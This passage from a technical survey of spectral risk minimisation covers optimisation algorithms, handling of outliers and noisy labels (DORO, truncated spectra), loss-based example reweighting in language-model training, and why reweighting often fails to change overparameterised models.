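| Liver | 76 | 36,547 | Hinge | 4.7 | 460.5 |
| Breast | 151 | 54,675 | Logistic | 5.6 | 125.3 |
| Breast | 151 | 54,675 | Hinge | 7.3 | 529.0 |

The Newton method was 6 to 98 times faster in these cases, and its final objectives were slightly lower. On simulated data with up to 2,250 examples and 45,000 features, it always finished within 100 seconds, while ADMM took more than 1,000 in the hardest cases. The ADMM baseline also works on the dual problem and is not the 2023 algorithm, so these times do not measure the Newton method's speedup over that algorithm.

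Practitioners usually have to solve the problem for many penalty strengths to find a good one. The method can speed this up by starting from the features selected at the previous strength and adding others only where the optimality conditions require them. On the liver data, with the hinge loss and the ESRM, this cut the average time per penalty strength from 5.7 seconds to 0.08 seconds.

The evidence is strongest for CVaR, because the other two spectra in the experiments, the ESRM with ρ = 0.1 and the extremile with r = 1.05, are close to the plain average. Under this ESRM, the largest loss has only about 10 per cent more weight than the smallest. The samples are also very small. With 76 examples and α = 0.15, CVaR depends on only about the 11 largest losses, so sampling error is likely to matter far more than small optimisation errors.

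### Choosing an algorithm

ADMM and the Newton method find accurate solutions for linear classifiers trained on a few thousand examples or fewer, and the Newton method works better when most features are irrelevant. SOREL also handles regression and larger samples if the penalty is strongly convex. If the spectrum is mild and a rough solution is acceptable, SGD with reasonably large batches may be enough. All the guarantees in the table assume convex losses except AdaCVaR's, which also covers non-convex models if the learner can nearly solve any weighted training problem.

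| Algorithm | Objective solved | Guarantee | Cost per step | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD on small batches | A flatter spectral risk than intended | Converges to within a bias that shrinks with batch size | One gradient per example in the batch | Learning rate, batch size |
| Ordered SGD | Spectral risk set by the batch | Converges to its own objective | Losses for the batch, gradients for the largest | Learning rate, batch size, number kept |
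| AdaCVaR | CVaR | Gap of order √(n log n/T) after T steps, plus the learner's error | Gradients for a sampled batch, plus updating the sampler | Learning rates for model and sampler |
| LSVRG | Smoothed spectral risk | Linear if ν ≥ 4nG²/μ; none at ν = 0 | Two gradients, plus a full pass at each sort | Learning rate, steps between sorts, ν |
| Prospect | Smoothed spectral risk | Linear for any ν > 0; none at ν = 0 | One gradient, plus of order n operations for the weights | Learning rate, ν |
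| SOREL | Spectral risk with a strongly convex penalty | Squared distance ε after of order 1/√ε rounds | Two gradients, plus a full pass and a sort per round | Learning rate, damping constant C |
| ADMM | Spectral risk of a linear model with an increasing loss | Optimality conditions within ε after of order 1/ε² rounds | Ordered subproblem and a least-squares or lasso problem on all the data | Schedule for β |
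| Semismooth Newton | The same with an ℓ1 penalty | Converges, at a linear rate near the optimum, under an error-bound condition | Ordered subproblem and a linear system with n unknowns | Schedules for two penalty parameters |

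## Outliers and noisy labels: when large losses should count for less

A rising spectrum is appropriate when large losses mark examples the model should handle better, but large losses often come from mistakes in the data. If an annotator labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, a good classifier has a large loss on that photograph, and the loss grows as the classifier improves. Spectral training then gives the mislabeled photograph more weight than the correctly labeled ones.

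### Five wrong labels in a hundred

Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 100 training examples, so it gives them all the same probability p of class 1. All of them belong to class 1, but five are wrongly labelled class 2. If p is above one half, these five have the largest losses. CVaR at α = 0.05 then averages only those five losses, so the wrong labels get all the weight. For each objective, the table shows the weight on the wrong labels when p is above one half, and the p that minimises the objective with the logistic loss.

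| Objective | Weight on the five wrong labels | Best p |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (ERM) | 5% | 0.95 |
| ESRM, ρ = 1 | 7.7% | 0.92 |
| Extremile, r = 2 | 9.8% | 0.90 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 10% | 0.90 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 100% | 0.50 |

As in the earlier 80/20 example, the model favours neither class once the minority labels have half the weight or more. The limits on how much weight a subpopulation can gain also apply to wrong labels. The extremile with r = 2 at most doubles their influence, while CVaR at α = 0.05 can multiply it by 20. A model with many parameters can lower its tail loss by memorising the wrong labels, and it may then misclassify new examples that resemble them.

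In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend within two years. They trained a small network on 5,049 examples with ERM, CVaR and the worst case over a χ² ball (χ²-DRO). Both robust methods had lower accuracy than ERM, on average and in the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training even though their losses fell steadily. The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the largest losses under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 examples were gone. On the remaining data, both robust methods became accurate and stable.

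This cleaning step must also have removed some hard but correct cases, so it does not prove that mistakes caused the trouble. A second test by Zhai and colleagues is more convincing. When they flipped 20 per cent of the labels in the cleaned data, ERM got slightly worse, while CVaR and χ²-DRO got much worse and became unstable again.

### Weights that fall with rank

The most direct remedy is to reverse the spectrum. In *Robust Unsupervised Learning via L-Statistic Minimization*, Maurer, Paudice and colleagues (2020) studied weights that never increase with rank and are zero above a cutoff ζ. The simplest version, a truncated spectrum, averages the smallest fraction ζ of the losses. The table applies it to model A's five losses (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.5) before and after a data error raises the largest to 25.

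| Objective | Weights | Largest loss 2.5 | Largest loss 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.65 | 12.90 |
| Mean | 0.2 each | 0.80 | 5.30 |
| Reversed extremile, r = 2 | 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12, 0.04 | 0.37 | 1.27 |
| Truncated, ζ = 0.8 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The reversed extremile is the expected value of the smaller of two randomly drawn losses. It reduces the effect of the error, and truncation removes that effect. Both objectives rank model A above model B, as the mean does.

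The objective is no longer convex when large losses count for less, because convexity depends on weights that do not decrease as the losses grow. For example, suppose we want the number w with the smallest average squared distance to the nearest two of the values 0, 1 and 5 from the earlier sections. The best answer is w = 0.5, which leaves out the 5 and has an average of 0.25. But w = 3, halfway between 1 and 5, is also a local minimum, with an average of 4. An algorithm that starts above 2.5 leaves out the 0 and ends at 3.

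Maurer and colleagues alternate between sorting the losses and improving the model with the weights fixed. With rising weights, this procedure can cycle, as it did between 2.89 and 1.78 in the section on LSVRG. Falling weights prevent this because the sorted order then gives the smallest weighted sum of any order, so re-sorting never raises the objective. The procedure may still stop at a poor local minimum. For clustering with the truncated spectrum, Maurer and colleagues proved that finding the best solution is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This holds even for a single cluster, where the solution to the ordinary problem is simply the mean of the points.

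### Clustering with outliers

K-means clustering places k centres among unlabelled points, and a point's loss is its squared distance to the nearest centre. Even with equal weights, this problem has local minima that are not global, so a falling spectrum has less of a downside here than in linear or logistic regression, which have no such minima under equal weights. In the method of Maurer and colleagues, each centre moves to the weighted average of the points nearest to it, and distant points get little or no weight.

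They tested it on images of clothing: 1,000 sneakers, 1,000 pairs of trousers and, as outliers, 250 images from each of eight other classes. At ζ = 0.5, which matches the true share of outliers, the two centres looked like a clean sneaker and a clean pair of trousers, while the centres from ordinary k-means blended several classes. Across cutoffs from 0.4 to 1, the method had a lower error on new sneakers and trousers than a standard procedure that removes outliers before clustering.

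Mehta and colleagues tested the same idea on handwritten digits, using SGD with batches of 256 instead of the alternating procedure. The training set had 1,000 images each of the digits 1 and 3, plus 125 of each other digit, so a third of the images were outliers. On test images of 1 and 3 only, accuracy in separating the two digits was 96.3 per cent with equal weights, 97.3 per cent with the truncated spectrum and 97.8 per cent with a reversed extremile. The reversed extremile made about 40 per cent fewer errors than equal weights, though equal weights already did well. On simulated data with three clusters and 100 outliers, both falling spectra reached 100 per cent accuracy, while equal weights did poorly.

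Both image tests suit the method because their outliers come from eight different classes. The guarantee of Maurer and colleagues requires the clean data to lie close to a good model and the outliers not to lie close to any other model. If all 1,000 outlying digits had been sevens, one of the two centres could have ended up among them. The user also has to choose ζ from an estimate of the share of outliers.

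### Dropping the largest losses and stressing the next ones

A falling spectrum protects against errors by giving up the protection of hard cases, which was the reason for using a spectral risk. Hu, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *Sum of Ranked Range Loss for Supervised Learning*, try to keep both. Their objective ignores the m largest losses and averages the next k − m:

(sum of the k largest losses − sum of the m largest losses)/(k − m).

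For model A with m = 1 and k = 3, this is (3.7 − 2.5)/2 = 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.4. In the example with 100 labels, setting m = 5 removes all five mistakes if they have the largest losses. Hu and colleagues argue that the average top-k loss only reduces the influence of outliers, whereas their objective can eliminate it.

The weights rise and then drop to zero, so the objective is not convex, but it is a difference of two convex functions. Its algorithm repeats two steps:

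1. Replace the subtracted sum of the m largest losses by its tangent at the current parameters.
2. Minimise the resulting convex function by SGD on the parameters and the threshold λ from the CVaR formula.

A convex function never lies below its tangent, so the function in step 2 is never below the true objective and equals it at the current parameters. Solving step 2 exactly therefore cannot raise the objective. The algorithm leads to a critical point, which may not be the minimum. The ADMM method from the previous section also handles rank-based losses of this kind, with the same limitation.

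The objective removes outliers completely only if the user knows their share. When the share is unknown, Hu and colleagues choose m and k with a clean validation set taken from the training data, so the user still has to find examples with reliable labels.

### DORO

Zhai and colleagues arrived at nearly the same objective from robust optimisation. They assume that a share ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary source of outliers. Among all ways to remove a share ε of the data, DORO takes the one that gives the lowest robust risk, which means removing the largest losses. For CVaR and n examples, of which the m = εn with the largest losses drop out, it minimises

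λ + (1/(α(n − m))) Σ (ℓᵢ − λ)₊

over λ and the model parameters, where the sum covers the remaining n − m examples. This is the ranked-range average with k = m + α(n − m). χ²-DORO applies the χ² ball to the remaining examples instead.

In practice the algorithm sorts each batch, drops its largest losses and takes a gradient step on the rest. But the number of outliers varies between batches. If 5 per cent of the data are outliers, nearly four in ten batches of 100 contain more than five of them, so dropping the five largest losses leaves some outliers in the tail. The algorithm also rounds down the number of examples it drops, so with ε = 0.005 it drops nothing from batches smaller than 200.

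The experiments used COMPAS, CelebA (162,770 photographs of celebrities, where the task is to recognise blond hair) and CivilComments (269,038 online comments, where the task is to recognise toxic ones). The table shows the test accuracy (%) for the group with the lowest accuracy, out of 4 groups in COMPAS and 16 in each of the other datasets.

| Data set | ERM | CVaR | CVaR-DORO | χ²-DRO | χ²-DORO |
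|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, though the confidence intervals overlap for the χ² methods on CelebA and for both pairs of methods on CivilComments. On CelebA, plain CVaR beat ERM by more than 12 points in worst-group accuracy, so outliers do not always cancel the benefit of tail training. However, average accuracy fell from 95.0 per cent with ERM to 82.8 per cent with CVaR. DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between epochs was 21 points for CVaR, 17 for CVaR-DORO and 9 for ERM.

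These results depend on group labels, which the method is meant to work without. Zhai and colleagues chose α, ε and the final model by worst-group accuracy on validation data with known groups. They also tried choosing the model without group labels, for example by the lowest CVaR, but found none of these strategies satisfactory.

With α = 0.2, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was highest at ε = 0.005, which they take as a guess at the true share of outliers. In theory ε only has to be at least that share, but larger values eventually lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8 per cent of the data, so at ε = 0.01, a value they used in several tests, the filter could remove the whole group.

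Zhai and colleagues also proved that if the average squared loss is bounded, the model with the lowest DORO risk has a CVaR on clean data within order √ε of the best possible, and that no method can improve on this rate. But their algorithm may not find that model. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. A filter of this kind can fail on the values 0, 1 and 5, for example. With ε = 1/3 and α = 1, DORO is the truncated average from above, and if it starts at a value greater than 2.5, it discards the 0 and keeps the 5.

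### Language models: easy examples in fine-tuning

Language-model training provides larger-scale tests of how much large losses should count. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) proposed FLOW, a method for teaching a pretrained model a new task without damaging its other abilities. FLOW computes each example's loss ℓ under the pretrained model and weights the example by e^(−ℓ/τ), where τ is the median loss. An example at the median gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice the median gets 0.14. This is exponential tilting with the sign reversed, except that the weights stay fixed during training.

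They fine-tuned two small models on 395,000 mathematics problems and measured accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), questions from many subjects (MMLU), short programs (MBPP) and commonsense reasoning.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B: before | Equal weights | FLOW | Llama 3.2 3B: before | Equal weights | FLOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24.5 | 63.4 | 62.6 | 26.0 | 67.0 | 65.6 |
| MMLU | 49.6 | 45.6 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 45.3 | 51.9 |
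| MBPP | 28.4 | 16.8 | 26.8 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Commonsense | 57.2 | 55.1 | 57.6 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 54.3 |

FLOW kept most of the gain in mathematics and avoided most of the loss in programming. A penalty on moving the parameters away from their pretrained values did nearly as well. Its average over the four tests was 0.8 points lower for Gemma and 0.6 points lower for Llama. Easy examples help here because they change the model less, so the experiment provides little evidence about mislabelled data.

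### Language models: hard examples in pretraining

*Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining* (Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of weighting texts by their current loss. LinUpper increases the weight with the loss up to the middle of the range and keeps it constant above that. Quadratic gives more weight to losses in the middle, and Extremes gives more weight to losses at both ends. The table shows the results for a 300-million-parameter model. It lists the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts held-out text, averaged over seven sources, and the accuracy averaged over four reasoning tests.

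| Weighting | Log perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.13 | 39.4% |
| LinUpper | 3.10 | 40.9% |
| Quadratic | 3.19 | 39.3% |
| Extremes | 3.21 | 39.8% |

LinUpper and Quadratic both reduce the weight of easy texts, but only Quadratic also reduces the weight of the hardest texts, which made predictions worse on this corpus. With LinUpper, the average score on 19 tests rose from 46.6 to 47.6 per cent for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 49.8 to 51.1 per cent for one with 7 billion. Scores rose on 11 of the tests for the smaller model and 14 for the larger.

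The supporting theorem caps each weight at twice the uniform weight, as does the extremile with r = 2. With no other restriction, the bound is best when the harder half of the examples get twice the uniform weight and the rest get none. This is CVaR at α = 0.5, and Sow and colleagues say it performs poorly in practice because it discards half the data. The theorem also assumes that a single model can minimise the loss on every example, which is impossible when labels contradict each other, so it cannot show that the weighting is safe with noisy data.

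*Take the Bull by the Horns (2024)* examined the losses of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on web text. The largest losses came mostly from noise, such as a long reference list, while a text with a moderate loss contained a useful explanation of psychology. The paper therefore favours examples with mid-ranked losses when continuing to train a model on new text.

In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Sow and colleagues' reweighting method in instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Compared with ordinary training, it raised MMLU accuracy from 39.4 to 42.9 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 31.9 to 45.3 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. But Sanyal and colleagues measured 54.3 per cent for the same Llama model before fine-tuning, so unless the two test procedures differ greatly, the reweighting may mainly have reduced how much accuracy Llama lost in training.

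Sometimes whole sources of text with high average losses should count for less. *Beyond Data Schedule (2026)* gives each source a weight inversely proportional to the square root of its average loss, so a source with a loss of 1 counts twice as much per token as one with a loss of 4. In a test on 30 billion tokens, this did about as well as a good fixed weighting, without the trial runs needed to find one.

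### Rare cases and errors with the same loss

Suppose a model has the same 10,000 losses on two training sets. In one set, the 100 largest losses come from wrong labels, and in the other, they come from patients with a rare disease. A rule that uses only the losses gives both sets the same weights, so it either trains on the errors or neglects the patients. Correct labels can also have large losses because the outcome depends partly on chance, and no weighting makes such outcomes predictable.

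Telling these cases apart takes further information. *ToReMi (2025)* reweights texts by topic and by how the model learns them, and *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* uses similarity between examples. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training (2023)* uses self-influence, a measure of how much training on an example changes the model's loss on that example. A text that resembles many good ones is less likely to be noise, but similarity can also mislead, because a case of a rare disease resembles little else in the data.

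Before choosing a spectrum, a practitioner therefore needs to estimate the share of wrong labels and the size of the smallest group that matters. If 0.5 per cent of the labels are wrong, they can receive at most 5 per cent of the weight under CVaR at α = 0.1, but up to half at α = 0.01. Dropping the largest losses is reasonable when errors are common and the important groups are much larger than the share dropped. When an important group is as rare as the errors, checking the labels by hand is safer. With 10,000 examples and α = 0.01, the tail contains only 100 examples at a time, although new examples enter it during training and need checking too.

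## Zero-one loss and overparameterised networks: when the weights change nothing

A steep spectrum can do harm when the largest losses come from wrong labels. The choice of spectrum may make no difference in two situations. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the classifier with the fewest errors has the lowest spectral risk under every spectrum. If a model has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, gradient descent can end at the same parameters whatever the weights are.

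### Counting errors

The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. If a classifier makes k errors on n examples, its sorted losses are n − k zeros followed by k ones, so its spectral risk is the sum of the k largest weights. Because the weights are non-negative, an additional error never lowers this sum. A classifier with the fewest errors therefore minimises every spectral risk.

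With 100 examples, CVaR at α = 0.2 gives a weight of 0.05 to each of the worst 20. A classifier with 10 errors has a CVaR of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The table shows the risks for other spectra and numbers of errors.

| Objective | 5 errors | 10 errors | 20 errors | 40 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| ESRM, ρ = 1 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Extremile, r = 2 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
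| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No objective gives a better value to a classifier with more errors, though CVaR and the maximum sometimes give the same value to classifiers with different numbers of errors. The value also does not depend on which examples a classifier gets wrong, so ten errors spread over all the patients in a hospital give the same value as ten errors on patients with the same rare disease.

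Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved a similar result in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* for DRO over f-divergence balls, which include χ² and KL balls. As long as the worst-case error rate is below 1, it ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate. Using the worst-case error rate to choose the strength of a penalty therefore selects the strength that gives the lowest ordinary error rate.

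### From the error count to the logistic loss

Training usually replaces the zero-one loss with a smoother one, such as the logistic loss. Two classifiers with the same number of errors can then have different spectral risks, so the equivalence no longer holds exactly. But Hu and colleagues showed that every stationary point of DRO is still a stationary point of ERM with some steeper loss. This is because DRO gives more weight to examples with larger losses, which has the same effect as making the loss steeper.

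For example, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive for a correct prediction. With a KL penalty coefficient of ν = 1, the robust objective is the logarithm of the average of 1 + e^(−m). Minimising it is the same as minimising the average of e^(−m), which is ERM with the exponential loss. Both losses favour putting each input in its more likely class, but the exponential loss is far more sensitive to outliers. At a margin of −10, the logistic loss is about 10 and the exponential loss is about 22,000.

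CVaR training is likewise ERM on the loss (ℓ − λ)₊ once λ reaches its optimal value. The modified loss still favours the more likely class if λ is below 0.69, the logistic loss of an undecided prediction. In the earlier 80/20 example, λ is 0.51 at α = 0.5 but 0.69 for α up to 0.4, so the model favours neither class at those lower values of α.

Spectral training can therefore change a classifier's error rate, but only by acting as a different surrogate for the error count. This may be why the top-k loss of Fan and colleagues lowered the average error rate on small data sets. The equivalence still allows better accuracy for particular groups, which plain CVaR achieved on CelebA, but it means that detecting such an improvement requires measuring accuracy by group.

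Hu and colleagues proposed letting the opponent change only the proportions of groups that the designer specifies, such as classes. They tested linear models on eight data sets, and robust training over single examples had a higher ordinary error rate than ERM on all of them. On the letter-recognition data, robust training over classes had the highest ordinary error rate, at 19.3 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for ERM and 15.2 per cent for robust training over single examples. After the worst allowed change in the class proportions, it had the lowest error rate, at 22.5 per cent, compared with 36.6 per cent for ERM and 34.7 per cent for robust training over single examples.

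### Choosing a model at random

The zero-one result assumes that a classifier always gives the same answer for the same input. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) dropped this assumption. Its classifier picks one of several models at random for each prediction, so its expected loss on an example can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose five models are each 90 per cent accurate and no two of them are wrong on the same example. Each has a zero-one CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. If a classifier picks one of the five at random, half the examples have an expected loss of 0.2 and the rest have none. CVaR falls to 0.2, while the average error stays at 10 per cent. Zhai and colleagues proved that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error.

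The example makes random choice look better than it is, because a majority vote of the five models would be right every time. Random choice beats a vote only on inputs that most of the models get wrong. If four of the five models misclassify an input, the vote is wrong, but random choice is right one time in five.

The algorithm trains the models one after another, and an example's weight grows exponentially with the number of earlier models that misclassified it. A linear program then sets the probability of picking each model to minimise CVaR on a validation set. Changing α only requires solving the linear program again.

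On COMPAS, CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the randomised classifiers had a much lower zero-one CVaR than ERM at small α and about the same at large α. Training 30 models took only three to six times as long as ERM, because every model started from the same partly trained network. The average error did not fall, and Zhai and colleagues note that improving the tail lowered accuracy on the majority. Random choice thus spreads the risk of an error over more people. It can also be gamed, for example by a credit card applicant who keeps applying until a favourable model comes up.

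### One exact fit for every weighting

An overparameterised model can reduce the loss on every training example, and so every spectral risk, to zero. Many parameter values may achieve this, and because the objective is zero at all of them, the training algorithm determines which one the model ends up with.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies this choice for every method that takes gradient steps on a weighted sum of the losses. The weights may change from step to step, so these methods include ERM, group DRO and the exact gradient method for spectral risks.

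A linear model with three parameters and two training examples shows the effect. The inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the targets are 1 and 2. The model predicts w₁ for the first example and w₂ for the second, and the loss is half the squared error. Any parameters of the form (1, 2, w₃) fit both examples exactly. With weights q₁ and q₂, the gradient is

(q₁(w₁ − 1), q₂(w₂ − 2), 0).

Its third component is always zero, so training that starts at zero never changes w₃. The table shows w₁ and w₂ for a step size of 1.

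| Weights | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.97, 1.94 | 1.00, 2.00 | 1.00, 2.00 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.00, 0.82 | 1.00, 1.76 | 1.00, 2.00 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.41, 2.00 | 0.88, 2.00 | 1.00, 2.00 |

The weights determine how quickly the model learns each example, but all three runs end at (1, 2, 0).

The same argument works whenever the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that no input is a weighted sum of the others. The gradient of the squared loss on an example is a multiple of its input, so every step adds a combination of the inputs to the parameters. Only one exact fit differs from the starting point by such a combination, and the model must converge to it if the training loss goes to zero. Zhai and colleagues also proved that the loss goes to zero if the step size is small enough and every example's weight converges to a positive limit.

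One check of this used six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, group DRO and a method that gave both classes equal total weight all converged to the same parameters.

*Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) extends the result to SGD with momentum and to Adam, as long as the training loss goes to zero. The extension to Adam is doubtful, because Adam rescales the step for each parameter separately. For a single input (1, 2), gradient descent moves the second parameter twice as far as the first, while Adam's first step moves both equally far, so the change in the parameters is no longer a multiple of the input.

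### Whether CVaR meets the assumptions

CVaR gives many examples a weight of zero, and an example that had zero weight throughout training could remain unfitted. In the example above, fixed weights of 1 and 0 would lead to (1, 0, 0), which is wrong on the second example. Zhai explains that the theorem requires positive limits so that no example drops out of the training set.

But the examples to which CVaR gives no weight change during training. At α = 0.5, it gives all the weight to the larger of the two losses. With a step size of 0.1, the first seven steps improve only the second prediction. The first loss is then larger, and the weight alternates between the two from there. The weights never converge, so CVaR violates the assumption, yet the model still approaches (1, 2, 0).

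For convex losses with smooth gradients, this holds for every spectral risk R. Let w* be an exact fit and L the largest rate at which any example's gradient changes. A step of size η along the weighted gradient reduces the squared distance to w* by at least 2η(1 − ηL)R(w). The squared distance cannot go below zero, so if η is less than 1/L, R(w) must go to zero. R is never smaller than the average loss, so every training loss also goes to zero. With linearly independent inputs and the squared loss, CVaR therefore leads to the same fit as ERM, even though it does not meet the condition on the weights. A positive shift cost would restore that condition, because the smoothed weights approach 1/n as the losses vanish.

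### Wide networks and classifiers

Zhai and colleagues extended the regression result to very wide fully connected networks. Such a network's parameters move so little during training that it behaves almost like a linear model whose features are the network's gradients at initialisation. If the example weights settle at positive limits, the outputs of the reweighted network and the ERM network differ by at most order (width)^(−1/4). Halving this bound requires a network 16 times as wide. Practical networks can change their features substantially during training, so the theorem may have little relevance to them. It also does not cover CVaR when the example weights keep switching.

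In classification, the logistic loss reaches zero only as the margins become infinite, so the parameters keep growing and only their direction can converge. For a linear classifier with linearly independent inputs, the direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. This result assumes that the training loss goes to zero, that the direction converges, and that every training example's weight stays above some positive value. The extremile and the ESRM meet the last condition, but CVaR does not.

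The limit is probably the same for CVaR. Every spectral risk lies between 1/n of the largest loss and the largest loss itself. The logistic loss falls exponentially with the margin, so a factor of n in the loss corresponds to a difference of ln n in the margin. For 10,000 examples that is about 9, which hardly matters once the margins are in the thousands. However, this argument applies to the models with the lowest risk for a given parameter length, not directly to the path of gradient descent.

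### Penalties and early stopping

A penalty on the parameters prevents an exact fit, so the weights can affect the final model. With the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖², the solution for the two training examples is w₁ = q₁/(q₁ + μ) and w₂ = 2q₂/(q₂ + μ).

| Penalty μ | Equal weights | Weights 0.9, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.998, 1.996 | 0.999, 1.980 |
| 0.1 | 0.83, 1.67 | 0.90, 1.00 |

The weights hardly matter at μ = 0.001. Raising μ to 0.1 makes them matter a great deal, but both models then fit the training data much worse. For wide networks and the squared loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that if the penalised model's training loss is below ε, its outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most the order of √ε. In the six-image test, the three methods reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1. They reached different parameters with a penalty of 10, at which the training loss no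 longer went to zero.

Stopping early can also preserve the effect of the weights, as the first column of the earlier table suggests. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small convolutional network on four classes of digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ERM, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40 and the common classes from the rare ones by step 150, but it could not tell the two rare classes apart until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70. These results were measured on the training images, so they show faster learning but not necessarily better predictions on new images.

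Their analysis of a simplified network explains the delay. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, ERM takes about √R times as long to separate the rare classes from each other as to separate the common ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size equalise these times but do not change the final fit.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that importance weights affected a deep network's predictions on CIFAR-10 early in training. The effect was clear with a squared penalty on the parameters but not with dropout, which switches off random units during training. However, Zhai and colleagues cite large benchmark comparisons in which robust methods did not significantly beat ERM, even with early stopping.

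### Other losses and smaller models

Weights lose their influence in classification because the logistic loss has an exponential tail. Suppose two inputs are perpendicular and equally long, and one example has ten times the weight of the other. Under gradient descent, both margins grow without limit, but the difference between them approaches ln 10, or about 2.3, so their ratio approaches 1. If the loss at a large margin m is instead 1/m, the ratio approaches the cube root of 10, or about 2.15, and the weights have a permanent effect.

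*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposed losses with such polynomial tails. Zhai and colleagues tried one on the six images for 10 million passes. With the logistic loss, the distance between the directions of the reweighted and ERM classifiers stopped growing at about 0.06, because the loss had become too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. With the polynomial loss, the distance exceeded 0.22 and was still growing. The weights therefore affect the classifier again, though they may not improve it.

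The theorem also doesn't apply when the model has fewer parameters than examples and cannot fit them all. This is common when developers retrain only the last layer of a network, as Mehta and colleagues did for the iWildCam photographs. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the best class weight for this setting, assuming two classes with normally distributed features and the squared loss. If a share p of the examples belongs to the rare class, c = (1 − p)/p is the ratio of the class sizes, and δ is the number of parameters per example, the weight on the rare class that minimises the error rate of the worse class is

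c + (c − 1)δ/(2p − δ).

With a rare class of 20 per cent and one parameter for every five examples, the weight that makes the two error rates equal is 7, although the common class is only four times as large. The weight grows without limit as δ approaches 0.4, and beyond that no weight can make them equal. Stromberg and colleagues likewise found that, on photographs of faces, the rare class needed more weight when fewer examples were available for retraining. So weights become less effective well before a model has as many parameters as examples.

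### Tests on deep networks

Large language models are another exception, because they are often trained on most of their text only about once and never fit it exactly. The theorem therefore does not contradict the gains that Sow and colleagues found in pretraining with weights based on the size of the loss, not its rank.

*Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues, 2023) tests similar weights on a wider range of deep networks. Its algorithm, RGD, weights each example in a batch by e^(min(ℓ, τ)/(τ+1)), which is exponential tilting with the loss capped at τ. With τ = 1, the largest possible weight is 1.65 times the smallest, so the method is about as mild as an ESRM with ρ = 0.5.

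| Task | ERM | RGD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 78.4% | 79.1% |
| GLUE language tasks, average score | 80.1 | 82.1 |
| BERT pretraining, hidden words | 71.31% | 71.35% |
| CIFAR-100 with very unequal classes, accuracy | 38.4% | 41.5% |

The largest gain was on the data with classes of unequal size. On ImageNet, two earlier methods for KL-based DRO without the cap reached 78.0 and 77.1 per cent accuracy, no better than ERM. Kumar and colleagues attribute part of the difference to outliers. When they gave 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images random labels, accuracy was 88.9 per cent with RGD and 70.8 per cent with ERM.

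Most of these results are averages, but Kumar and colleagues also measured the tail in a test where a network had to learn to distinguish 20 handwritten characters, given one example of each. Over many such tasks, average accuracy rose from 91.3 to 93.0 per cent, and accuracy on the worst tenth of the tasks from 84.3 to 86.6 per cent. The tail improved slightly more than the average, as one would expect from mild weights.

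Recent evidence on spectral objectives in deep networks is less favourable. CVaR training had no advantage in the tail in the 2026 comparison by Löhr and colleagues.

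## Spectral weights on perturbations, returns and language-model responses

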